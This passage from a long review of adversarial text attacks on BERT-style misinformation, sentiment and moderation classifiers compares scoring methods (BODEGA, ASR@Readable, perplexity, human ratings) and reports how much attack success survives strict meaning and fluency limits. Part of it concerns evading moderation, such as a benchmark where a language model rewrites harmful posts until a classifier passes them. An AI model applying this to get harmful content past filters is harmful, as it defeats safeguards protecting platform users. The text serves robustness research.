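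Overall accuracy doesn't show whether an attack works equally well on both classes. An early version of the generator had learned to attack in only one direction. It reduced overall accuracy to 66%, but the classifier labelled 99.8% of the positive reviews correctly and only 28.4% of the negative ones.

### One score for everything

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion created BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers, to avoid fixed quality thresholds. It gives each altered text a score:

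BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its label and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model designed to judge machine translations and other generated text against a reference version. It runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Character similarity is

1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text),

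where the number of edits is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters that turn one text into the other. Changing "dull" to "flat" in "The film was dull from start to finish." takes 4 edits in a text of 39 characters, so the character similarity is 0.90. If BLEURT gave the pair 0.80, the score would be 0.72 when the label changed and 0 when it didn't. The benchmark averages the scores over all the texts, including the failures.

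The score has no term for fluency, grammar or naturalness. Misspelling "dull" as "dlul" takes only two edits and gives a character similarity of 0.95, whereas a fluent paraphrase that rearranges the sentence would have a much lower similarity. Multiplying also fixes the trade-off between similarity and success, since halving the character similarity of every text lowers the score as much as halving the attack's success rate.

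In BODEGA's untargeted setting, confusion counts any change of label, even when the classifier misclassified the original and correctly classified the altered version, so it differs slightly from the attack success rate. The benchmark also has a targeted setting, limited to misinformation that the classifier originally caught, which is closer to what someone evading a filter wants.

### A worked example

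*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) uses the BODEGA score to test TREPAT, an attack that asks a large language model to rephrase a text. TREPAT-simple submits the rephrasings whole. TREPAT-full splits them into small edits and applies these gradually until the classifier's label changes. The table gives the results against a BERT classifier that detects propaganda in sentences, with a limit of 50 queries per sentence. The last column is the product of the three averages before it.

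| Attack | Labels changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | Reported BODEGA score | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAT-simple | 56.25% | 0.5367 | 0.4620 | 0.1560 | 0.1395 |
| TREPAT-full | 38.70% | 0.7124 | 0.8159 | 0.2307 | 0.2249 |
| BERT-Attack | 34.62% | 0.7221 | 0.9186 | 0.2307 | 0.2296 |

TREPAT-simple changed far more labels than BERT-Attack, but its score is about a third lower. Dividing each score by the share of labels changed gives the average quality of a successful attack, which is 0.28 for TREPAT-simple and 0.67 for BERT-Attack. At an average quality of 0.28, TREPAT-simple would have to change 83% of the labels to match BERT-Attack's score.

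The last two columns differ because BODEGA multiplies each text's scores before averaging. Suppose an attack has two successes, one with semantic and character similarities of 0.9 and 0.9, and the other with 0.3 and 0.1. Their products are 0.81 and 0.03, which average 0.42. Multiplying the average semantic similarity, 0.6, by the average character similarity, 0.5, gives 0.30. BODEGA's score is higher than the product of the averages whenever texts that keep more of their characters also tend to keep more of their meaning. The gap is widest for TREPAT-simple, probably because its rewrites range from light edits to complete rephrasings.

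BERT-Attack ranks above TREPAT-simple only because the score includes character similarity. Without that term, TREPAT-simple would score 0.5625 × 0.5367 = 0.30 and BERT-Attack 0.25. Someone trying to get a message past a filter has little reason to care how many of the original characters survive. Character similarity is useful for attacks that swap lookalike letters, where BLEURT may give a low score even though a person could still read the word, but it penalises paraphrases simply for changing the wording.

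TREPAT-full and BERT-Attack have the same combined score to four decimal places, but with different mixtures of success and quality. The score alone doesn't show this difference, but Przybyła and colleagues also report its components. They also had two linguists judge separately which attack's text read more naturally, which the score doesn't measure.

### Counting only messages that people can still read

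None of these formats deals well with an edit that removes the violation itself, like the one that called the referee an entertainer instead of a clown. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a success rate that excludes such cases. In its benchmark, a language model repeatedly rewrites harmful posts from Chinese platforms in response to a moderation classifier's decisions. The same model also compares each rewritten post with its original and rates from 1 to 5 how well a reader could still recover the harmful meaning.

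The benchmark converts the rating r into a comparison score c = (r − 1)/4, so a rating of 3 becomes 0.5. For N posts,

ASR@Readable = (number of posts that pass the classifier and have c ≥ 0.5) ÷ N.

"Readable" here means that the harmful intent is still recognisable, not that the post is fluent. A post full of misspellings and code words can therefore count as readable if its harmful intent is still recognisable. For advertising posts that include contact details, a rating of 3 means that the details are mostly intact but take considerable reasoning to work out.

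N also includes posts that the classifier would have missed without any rewriting. These made up 38% of posts on average across the seven leading language models that Jian and colleagues tested as moderators, so readers should compare ASR@Readable with that figure rather than zero.

To check the ratings against human judgement, Jian and colleagues sampled 520 rewritten posts, half with comparison scores of at least 0.5 and half below. Human annotators then decided whether each of the 438 posts that had passed the classifier still conveyed its harmful intent.

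| Comparison score | People recognised the intent | People did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 228 | 44 | 272 |
| Below 0.5 | 128 | 38 | 166 |

People recognised the intent in 228 of the 272 posts that the model counted as readable, a precision of 83.8%, and in 128 of the 166 posts that it rejected, or 77%. A post that the model accepts is therefore only slightly more likely to be recognisable than one it rejects.

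Jian and colleagues conclude that ASR@Readable is a lower bound on what people would count as a success. Their figures support this only when the model rejects enough posts. If 100 posts pass the classifier and the model accepts 60 of them, people would recognise the intent in about 81 at the rates in the table, so the metric is too low. If the model accepts 95, people would recognise the intent in about 83, so the metric is too high. The model's ratings also guide the rewriting, so the search favours posts that the model rates highly, whether or not people can understand them.

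### What the automatic measures miss

Perplexity measures how predictable wording is, which is different from how well written it is. For example, "The film was good" will normally have a lower perplexity than "The film was a slog", so an attack that replaced the second sentence with the first would improve its fluency score even though it reversed the review's verdict.

Perplexity also depends on the kind of text. Liu and colleagues ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier on two collections of film reviews. The average perplexity was 132 for the longer reviews and 408 for the shorter ones. TextFooler changed a larger share of the words in the short reviews (15% against 6%), but short texts also give a language model less context. The results table omits the perplexity of the unaltered reviews, so readers can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of length. They can for CLARE,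 because Li and colleagues reported a perplexity of 63 for unaltered news stories.

An attack can add few grammar errors and still produce text with high perplexity. Liu and colleagues compared their attack, HydraText, with four others on news stories. Of those four, PSO increased the number of grammar errors the least, by only 0.67%, but its texts had the highest perplexity, at 387. PSO chooses replacements that share basic units of meaning with the original word, which may keep the sentence structure intact while introducing unusual words.

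Text with a low error count can still seem ungrammatical to people. Both Liu's and Li's groups used LanguageTool, the checker that missed most of the wrong verb forms in Chiang and Lee's test. On short film reviews, PSO raised the error count by 1.2%, yet one of its reviews contained the phrase "a much performance by Arliss Howard". A checker can also flag slang or dropped punctuation that nobody on a social network would notice. Li's group counts added errors per text and Liu's group gives a percentage increase, so their figures can't be converted without knowing how many errors the originals contained.

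Similarity scores have the most serious weakness, because papers rely on them to show that an attack kept the meaning. Chiang and Lee found that a sentence encoder barely distinguishes synonyms from antonyms. In one review that Liu and colleagues print, PSO changed "as saccharine as it is disposable" to "as saccharine as it is convenient". The program counted this as a success because the classifier labelled the new version positive, even though the change removed half of the criticism.

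Automatic scores can match human judgments of fluency and similarity. In the grey-box study, Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers about 50 altered reviews per attack in each of two accuracy bands. As with the automatic scores, TextFooler's reviews were rated the most natural and the closest to the originals, and HotFlip's did worst. But good scores on similarity and fluency don't establish that a text is valid. TextFooler scored better than the generator on both, yet the workers found that the generator's reviews were the most likely to keep their original sentiment.

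### When people checked the winners

BLEURT should do better than an ordinary sentence encoder, because its training included examples of contradiction. The InCrediblAE competition, in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers, was a hard test for BLEURT. The organisers ranked the teams by average BODEGA score (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*).

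The organisers then took 100 successful texts from each team for manual evaluation. All 600 came from a fact-checking task, in which the classifier reads a claim together with evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports it. The classifier had undergone adversarial training, meaning its training data included correctly labelled adversarial texts. One contestant and one organiser judged whether each altered text kept the original's meaning, changed it or made no sense, and a third person settled disagreements.

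The table compares their verdicts with the automatic results for the same task and classifier. The last column estimates the share of attempts that both changed the label and kept the text's meaning, by multiplying the separate shares for each.

| Team | Labels changed | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to people | Label changed and meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
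| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores came last in the human ranking, and the two with the lowest came first. The overall leaderboard, which averaged five tasks and three classifiers, had the same two teams at the top and the same two at the bottom. Semantic similarity alone predicted the human judgments no better. TextTrojaners scored 0.84 and kept the meaning of 7 of 100 texts, while MMU_NLP scored 0.78 and kept the meaning of 96. Across all six teams, 289 of the 600 "successful" texts kept their meaning.

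TextTrojaners and OpenFact replaced whole words, and OpenFact's replacements included times and places. Changing 1990 to 1991 alters only one character, so every similarity score stays high. But the change can make a true claim false, in which case the classifier is right to change its label. SINAI and MMU_NLP largely swapped letters for lookalike characters, which leaves the words legible.

The organisers chose fact-checking because small changes matter so much there, and the gap between people and BLEURT is probably narrower for film reviews or long news articles. The judges also found the task difficult. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is too much disagreement to separate teams a few points apart, but it can't explain a difference between 7% and 96%.

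The human ranking is also incomplete, because it covers only successful attacks. SINAI came first with 99%, but it changed the label on just half of the texts. MMU_NLP and TurQUaz lead on the combined measure in the last column, with 65% and 62%, but 100 judged texts each are too few to separate them. The judges also rated only meaning, not appearance. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that readers may refuse to engage with a post whose letters look distorted, and the competition didn't measure that.

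### What to look for in a results table

A reader can't judge an attack from a table that lacks any of the following:

- The number of texts attempted and the classifier's error rate before the attack, with separate success rates for each direction. For moderation, the one that matters is from "forbidden" to "allowed".
- Every quality threshold, and whether the attack program knew about it during the search.
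- Quality figures for the unaltered texts as well as the altered ones. A perplexity of 90 is a small loss if the originals had 80 and a large one if they had 30.
- The query limit. On hyperpartisan news articles, BERT-Attack changed 96% of a BERT classifier's labels in the InCrediblAE organisers' tests, using about 650 queries per article. With a limit of 50 in Przybyła and colleagues' TREPAT experiments, it changed none.
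- Human judgements of whether the altered texts keep their original label, with the number of texts and how often the judges agreed. The two linguists in the TREPAT study, choosing the better of two texts, agreed 75% of the time on meaning but only 63% on naturalness, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

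## How much attack success is left when the text must read well?

Strict quality limits remove most of the success of attacks that swap single words. When Morris and colleagues reran TextFooler under limits tight enough for people to agree that the altered text kept its meaning, the attack's success rate against BERT classifiers fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Later experiments with milder limits or better search methods leave more success, in some cases over half.

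### What people thought of the original attacks

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving both meaning and grammar. Morris and colleagues tested that claim by running TextFooler against BERT on three collections of reviews: IMDB (full-length film reviews), Yelp (business reviews) and MR (single sentences from film reviews). They also tested GeneticAttack against an LSTM on IMDB. GeneticAttack is a 2018 program that keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most effective ones.

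For each attack and collection, ten paid workers compared each of 100 successful texts with its original. They rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The researchers didn't ask how similar the texts were, because people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

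The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

On MR, workers also saw original and altered sentences in random order and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They mistook 43% of TextFooler's sentences for originals and 19% of the originals for altered ones.

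### Setting the limits from human ratings

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses the same search as TextFooler but accepts fewer swaps. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler.

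With the word limit in place, they produced texts at five minimum levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, workers on average agreed that the texts kept their original meaning. TextFooler's sentence limit corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88, but it uses a different sentence encoder, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

Finally, TFAdjusted rejects any swap that adds an error LanguageTool can detect. It applies all three limits at every step of the search.

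The table shows the results for BERT. SNLI and MNLI are inference datasets, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
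| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with new grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Texts with new grammar errors, TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Workers' accuracy at spotting altered text, TextFooler | – | – | 69.2% | – | – |
| Workers' accuracy at spotting altered text, TFAdjusted | – | – | 58.8% | – | – |

The success rate fell to between 6% and 16% of its earlier level, and the text still had flaws. The Yelp rating was slightly below 4, and workers spotted altered sentences more often than they would have by chance. The zeros for grammar mean only that LanguageTool found no new errors, which was guaranteed because the attack had used LanguageTool to choose its swaps.

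A larger run on MR gave a similar result. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial texts (77%) and TFAdjusted produced 825 (9%). When Morris and colleagues used each set for adversarial training, TextFooler's texts lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews and TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack.

They also printed ten randomly chosen attacks on MR. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. In the review where TFAdjusted succeeded, it changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", while TextFooler changed the phrase to "clever smithereens". Some of the lost successes had little value because TextFooler had changed the review's meaning. For example, it turned "beautifully articulated portrayals" into "terribly jointed portrayals", so the classifier had good reason to call the new review negative.

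### Which limit costs the most

Morris and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which limit made the attack less successful, removing one limit at a time and repeating the attack. The table gives the success rates.

| Limits in force | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
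| No sentence-similarity limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word-similarity limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

Removing the grammar check raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset. Removing the word limit restored most of the lost success, and on IMDB it raised success slightly above TextFooler's original 85.0%. The sentence limit alone had little effect on IMDB, probably because changing one word barely affects the encoding of a long review, but it still held success to 52.9% on MR, where each text is a single sentence.

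Preserving meaning reduced attack success the most in this experiment. The grammar result is less certain, because the ablation tested LanguageTool, which misses most wrong verb forms. The word limit doesn't catch them either, because Chiang and Lee found that other forms of a word lie closer to it in the embedding than true synonyms do. A checker that caught every wrong form would probably have reduced attack success more than LanguageTool did.

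TFAdjusted also has no limit on perplexity, so the ablation can't show how much requiring fluent text reduces attack success. The reduction can be large, as when Li and colleagues' language-model filter more than halved TextFooler's success on news stories.

### Looser limits mistaken for a better attack

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than GeneticAttack's developers had reported for theirs, but the two attacks had different limits. GeneticAttack required a word similarity of at least 0.75 and TextFooler only 0.5, so the higher rate doesn't by itself show that TextFooler's search was better.

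Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both search methods under the same limits on 1,000 MR reviews. The table shows success rates and the average number of queries per review.

| Search method | TextFooler's limits | TFAdjusted's limits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler: one word at a time | 91.1%, 77 queries | 10.6%, 27 queries |
| GeneticAttack: population of texts | 95.0%, 3,226 queries | 12.0%, 4,432 queries |

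GeneticAttack's search was more successful under both sets of limits, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from accepting worse swaps. Changing the search moved the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the limits moved it by more than 80. The extra success was also expensive. GeneticAttack's search needed 42 times as many queries under the loose limits and 164 times as many under the strict ones. (The 91.1% for TextFooler differs from the 86.6% in the earlier comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why, but a gap of that size doesn't affect the conclusion.)

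A paper that introduces a new search and new limits together therefore can't show which one raised the success rate.

### Were the limits too strict?

Hauser and colleagues object that limits of 0.9 and 0.98 reject many swaps that people accept. Morris and colleagues set the limits where the average rating reached "agree", but workers still considered some swaps below them faithful. One of the ten printed attacks may be an example. A reviewer called a film "passable" as a choice for a date, and TextFooler changed the word to "presentable". Many readers would allow that change, but TFAdjusted found no acceptable version of the review.

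If the limits were much too strict, relaxing them slightly should restore much of the attack success. Hauser and colleagues tested TextFooler with several looser settings, in each case comparing the altered text with the original instead of the previous version. They attacked BERT classifiers for news topics and for Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on news | Success on Yelp |
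|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Even the mildest sentence limit removed almost half of the attack's success on Yelp and more than two thirds on news. At 0.8 and 0.90, the attack succeeded about as rarely as TFAdjusted had on film reviews. Success therefore falls sharply even without the exact limits that Morris and colleagues chose, but the choice of limits affects how much success remains. Hauser and colleagues didn't ask people to rate complete texts at each setting, so we can't tell from the table which row comes closest to human judgement.

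The remaining attack success is also fairly easy to reduce. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on additional texts with randomly swapped words, the rates in the bottom row fell to 4.5% and 2.9%.

### Better searches and whole paraphrases

Morris and colleagues tested only word swaps and noted that BERT might be less robust against paraphrases. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, compared both kinds of attack under one set of limits. Each text had to have a sentence similarity to the original of at least 0.8 and a length within 30 characters of it. It also had to pass two model-based checks, one for contradictions with the original and one for acceptable English. These limits are looser than TFAdjusted's, mainly because none applies to individual words.

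The targets were sentiment classifiers for short film reviews and financial news. The table includes a paraphrasing model that Roth and colleagues trained to fool each classifier.

| Attack | Success on film reviews | Queries | Success on financial news | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| Best word-swap attack | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

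Here the search mattered much more than it had for Morris and colleagues. Among attacks that took their words from an embedding, as TextFooler does, one that made about ten times as many queries as another raised success on film reviews from 67.7% to 86.9%. A longer search can find acceptable versions when the limits allow plenty of them, but TFAdjusted's limits may allow none.

Automatic limits this loose let through many texts whose correct label has changed. In a small check on financial news, people judged that 59% of the paraphraser's successful texts kept their original label, compared with 50% for the best word-swap attack. After multiplying by the success rates, about 52% of the paraphraser's attempts and 46% of the word-swap attack's both fooled the classifier and kept the label. Before its training, the paraphraser kept the label every time but fooled the classifier only about an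 eighth as often.

Those estimates may be too low for the trained paraphraser. It found an average of 27.6 successful versions per financial text, and one of the others might have kept the label, though an attacker would still have to work out which one.

The R&R attack by Xu and colleagues fooled BERT on 54% of news stories at a minimum sentence similarity of 0.95, compared with 17% for TextFooler. Xu and colleagues then added a filter before the classifier to remove words that a language model scores as out of place. With the filter, R&R's success rate fell to 22% and TextFooler's to 6%.

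Xu and colleagues came closer to testing fluency than the TFAdjusted experiment did. They ran the filter on three attacks and two datasets, and in all six cases it removed more than half of the successful adversarial texts. However, the filter wasn't part of the attacks' search, which probably exaggerates its effect.

### Moderation classifiers

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) comes closest to repeating the TFAdjusted experiment on a moderation task. It tested TextFooler and TFAdjusted on several datasets, including offensive tweets. TextFooler's attack success rate was 90% or more on film reviews. TFAdjusted's did not exceed 12% on any dataset, so it did about as badly on offensive tweets as it had on sentiment.

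The results also depended on the sentence encoder. With the encoder TextFooler uses, TFAdjusted stayed below 3% on every dataset and produced fewer than 25 usable texts per 1,000 attempts. The higher rates came from the paper's new encoder, which may simply have been less strict.

Xu and colleagues' results are less discouraging for attackers. They tested hate-speech and fake-news classifiers, requiring each altered text to have a sentence similarity of at least 0.95 to the original. The table shows the success rates against BERT and the workers' average score for whether the altered hate-speech texts kept their label. The last column multiplies that score by the success rate on hate speech.

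| Attack | Success on fake news | Success on hate speech | Label score, hate speech | Estimated success with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 29.9% | 30.6% | 0.46 | 14% |
| CLARE | 48.9% | 31.0% | 0.81 | 25% |
| R&R | 57.0% | 55.3% | 0.76 | 42% |

These estimates are rough, because the label scores come from a small sample and the success rates appear to pool both directions of attack. Still, with a good search, R&R kept a success rate far above the 5–15% that TFAdjusted managed. R&R did about as well against a larger classifier. It succeeded on 55.7% of the hate-speech texts against RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT.

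In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) varied how many neighbouring words an attack on toxicity classifiers could choose from. Close neighbours are more likely to preserve meaning, so shortening the list is a crude way to maintain quality. On offensive tweets, cutting the list from 50 words to 5 reduced the attack's success rate from 70.0% to 33.7%. On comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the same cut reduced it only from 98.4% to 86.0%.

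The Wikipedia result suggests that not every classifier becomes hard to fool when the candidates are closer in meaning. But Bespalov and colleagues kept TextFooler's loose sentence limit throughout, so they didn't test whether attacks on those comments would still succeed under limits as strict as TFAdjusted's.

They also tried the attack with and without a rule that each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word. Against the tweet classifier, the main version of the attack succeeded 72.4% of the time without the rule and 72.2% with it. As in the TFAdjusted ablation, a simple grammar rule barely reduced the success rate. The pattern is similar when researchers filter finished texts. In *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024), a grammar checker removed about 50,000 toxic adversarial texts, fewer than the roughly 137,000 removed by a later check that the texts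 were still toxic.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) gives a more recent but less direct comparison. On one of its datasets, TextFooler fooled a BERT classifier 66.7% of the time, while an attack called A2T, which has tighter limits, did so 25.4% of the time. The version of A2T that Bespalov and colleagues describe considers 20 neighbouring words instead of 50 and may change at most a tenth of the text. A2T also ranks words differently, so the limits may not explain the whole gap.

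BERT and RoBERTa are old models, so these percentages don't carry over to current moderation systems. A classifier with a low attack success rate under strict limits may still be vulnerable to unreadable text. In 2024, researchers who placed no limits on readability found that nonsense strings nearly always defeated a moderation model of that time.

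## What do human readers notice in adversarial text?

Readers often sense that something is wrong with adversarial text, though they also suspect many unaltered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults about the output of nine word-substitution attacks. The readers believed a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts and 21.43% of the originals. They gave 71.86% of the adversarial texts their original label, compared with 88.78% of the originals.

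Half the texts in this part of the survey were adversarial, so the readers were right about 69% of the time. Morris and colleagues' smaller test of TextFooler gave almost the same figure.

### Nine attacks compared

All the texts were film or business reviews of at most 50 words, and every adversarial one had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each person first read five adversarial texts and five originals, one at a time. They labelled each text positive or negative, answered a question about its grammar, rated how clear its meaning was and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then tried to find the changed words in four more adversarial texts, and finally compared those four with their originals.

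The table gives the results for each attack. Readers rated clarity and how well each text preserved the original meaning from 1 to 4, where 4 is best. FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, and IGA also uses evolutionary search. Kuleshov and PWWS search greedily, as TextFooler does.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration | Clarity | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
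| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

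Readers labelled BAE's and CLARE's texts correctly only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Both attacks take their words from a masked language model, which tends to produce fluent wording with the wrong meaning, and readers found their texts suspicious less often than average. Readers gave TextFooler's and Kuleshov's texts the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered reviews, but found more than 60% of them suspicious. CLARE's result is the most surprising, given how well it did in its developers' own tests.

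FGA did well on both counts, but the comparison favours it because FGA and IGA may change at most 20% of a text's words, while the survey included texts from the other attacks with up to 40% changed.

The survey also contained more heavily altered texts than these attacks normally produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced the sample across levels of change, and about two in five judgements in the first part concerned texts with more than 30% of their words changed. In Jin and colleagues' tests, TextFooler changed only about one word in six. The overall suspicion rate of 60% is therefore probably too high for typical output.

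An adversarial text has to keep its label and avoid suspicion to deceive readers as well as the classifier. The paper doesn't report how many texts did both, but its totals imply that between 12% and 40% did. If readers' judgements of label and suspicion were unrelated, the share would be about 29%. For unaltered reviews, the totals imply a range of 67% to 79%.

### Unclear meaning and the number of changes

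The less clear readers found an adversarial text, the more often they suspected it. They suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts they gave the lowest clarity rating, 75.7% of those rated 2, 56.7% of those rated 3 and 25.5% of those given the highest rating. They also suspected 21.4% of unaltered reviews, so adversarial texts that read clearly attracted little more suspicion than ordinary ones. However, the same person answered the questions about clarity and suspicion within moments, so a single bad impression may have affected both answers.

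Readers also became more suspicious and found the meaning less clear as more words were changed. But the number of changes had no measurable effect on whether they gave the text its original label. This fits how the attacks work, since a single swap can reverse a review's verdict while ten harmless swaps can leave it intact.

When readers suspected a text, they picked out 45% of the words the attack had changed. In the second part, where they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%. But someone picking the right number of words at random would have found about a quarter of the changes, because the attacks had changed roughly a quarter of the words in these texts.

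People with professional English suspected 64.6% of the adversarial texts, more than native or bilingual speakers (57.0%) and people with limited English (54.8%). Dyrmishi and colleagues take this to mean that the professional group was better at detection. But their breakdown covers only adversarial texts, so that group may simply have been more suspicious of all texts.

### Do grammar errors make readers suspicious?

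A table from Dyrmishi and colleagues may show that grammar errors make a text seem less natural, although the researchers conclude that they don't. The table groups the adversarial texts by readers' answers about grammar and gives the share of each group that readers suspected.

| Answer about grammar | Share suspected |
|---|---|
| Yes | 44.6% |
| No | 73.0% |
| Not sure | 63.6% |

The paper takes "yes" to mean that the reader saw errors, which implies that people suspected texts with errors less often than texts without them. The paper calls this surprising. But the questionnaire asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?" If the table uses the answers as people gave them, "yes" means that the grammar was fine, and readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical. Grammar errors would then be a strong warning sign.

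Other results in the paper fit the second reading better. When readers compared adversarial texts with their originals, they answered a differently worded question, about whether the attack had introduced errors. They said yes for 55.4% of BERT-Attack's texts, the highest share of any attack, and for 16.4% of CLARE's, the lowest. According to the paper, readers who saw the texts alone found errors in just 23.7% of BERT-Attack's texts, the lowest share, and in 53.8% of CLARE's, the highest. Across all nine attacks, the two sets of figures correlate at about −0.9. The two questions covered different texts, but it is hard to see why attacks that add more errors would produce texts with fewer. The pattern makes sense if the figures for texts seen alone give the share that readers found grammatical.

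The paper also reports that readers saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found more. These results also no longer conflict if the meaning of "yes" is reversed.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers may have converted the answers before making the table. Anyone could check, since Dyrmishi (2023) published the questionnaire answers as a dataset, *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*. Until someone does, the study isn't good evidence that attackers can ignore grammar. In a later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi repeats the original conclusion in a softer form, saying that minor mistakes didn't necessarily make a text feel unnatural if its meaning was clear.

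The study gives firmer evidence that automatic grammar checking flags fewer adversarial texts than readers do. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the texts, but readers who saw them beside the originals said that 40.6% contained new errors.

### Suspicion by degrees

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, asked paid workers to rate 3,015 texts on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text unaided) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). This scale separates faint doubt from near certainty, which a yes-or-no question cannot do. The texts were short film reviews and versions of them altered by TextFooler, BAE, a faster version of GeneticAttack or a program that misspells words.

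| Text | Average rating | Share rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.05 | 17% |
| GeneticAttack, faster version | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Misspelling attack | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

Adversarial texts averaged 2.42 overall, which is on the human side of the scale. Workers thought a computer had probably or certainly altered only 27% of them. The first two attacks in the table scored close to the unaltered reviews, and the differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

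These readers seem much less suspicious than those in the earlier survey. To reconcile the two studies, Tonni and colleagues try counting every rating above 1 as suspicion, which raises the figure for adversarial texts to 71%. But it also raises the figure for unaltered reviews to 61%, compared with only 21% in the earlier survey. A better comparison is how often readers would be right on an even mix of altered and unaltered texts, leaving out the "uncertain" ratings. They would be right about 56% of the time in this study and 69% in the earlier one.

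The unusually heavy changes to the texts in the earlier survey may explain part of the gap. They could also explain why TextFooler and BAE ranked in the opposite order. Readers in the earlier survey suspected TextFooler more often than BAE, while these workers gave BAE the higher ratings. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

The workers also disagreed with one another. Three people rated each of 315 texts, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. To measure disagreement, the researchers took the median rating m for each text and averaged the distances from it:

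δ = (|r₁ − m| + |r₂ − m| + |r₃ − m|) / 3.

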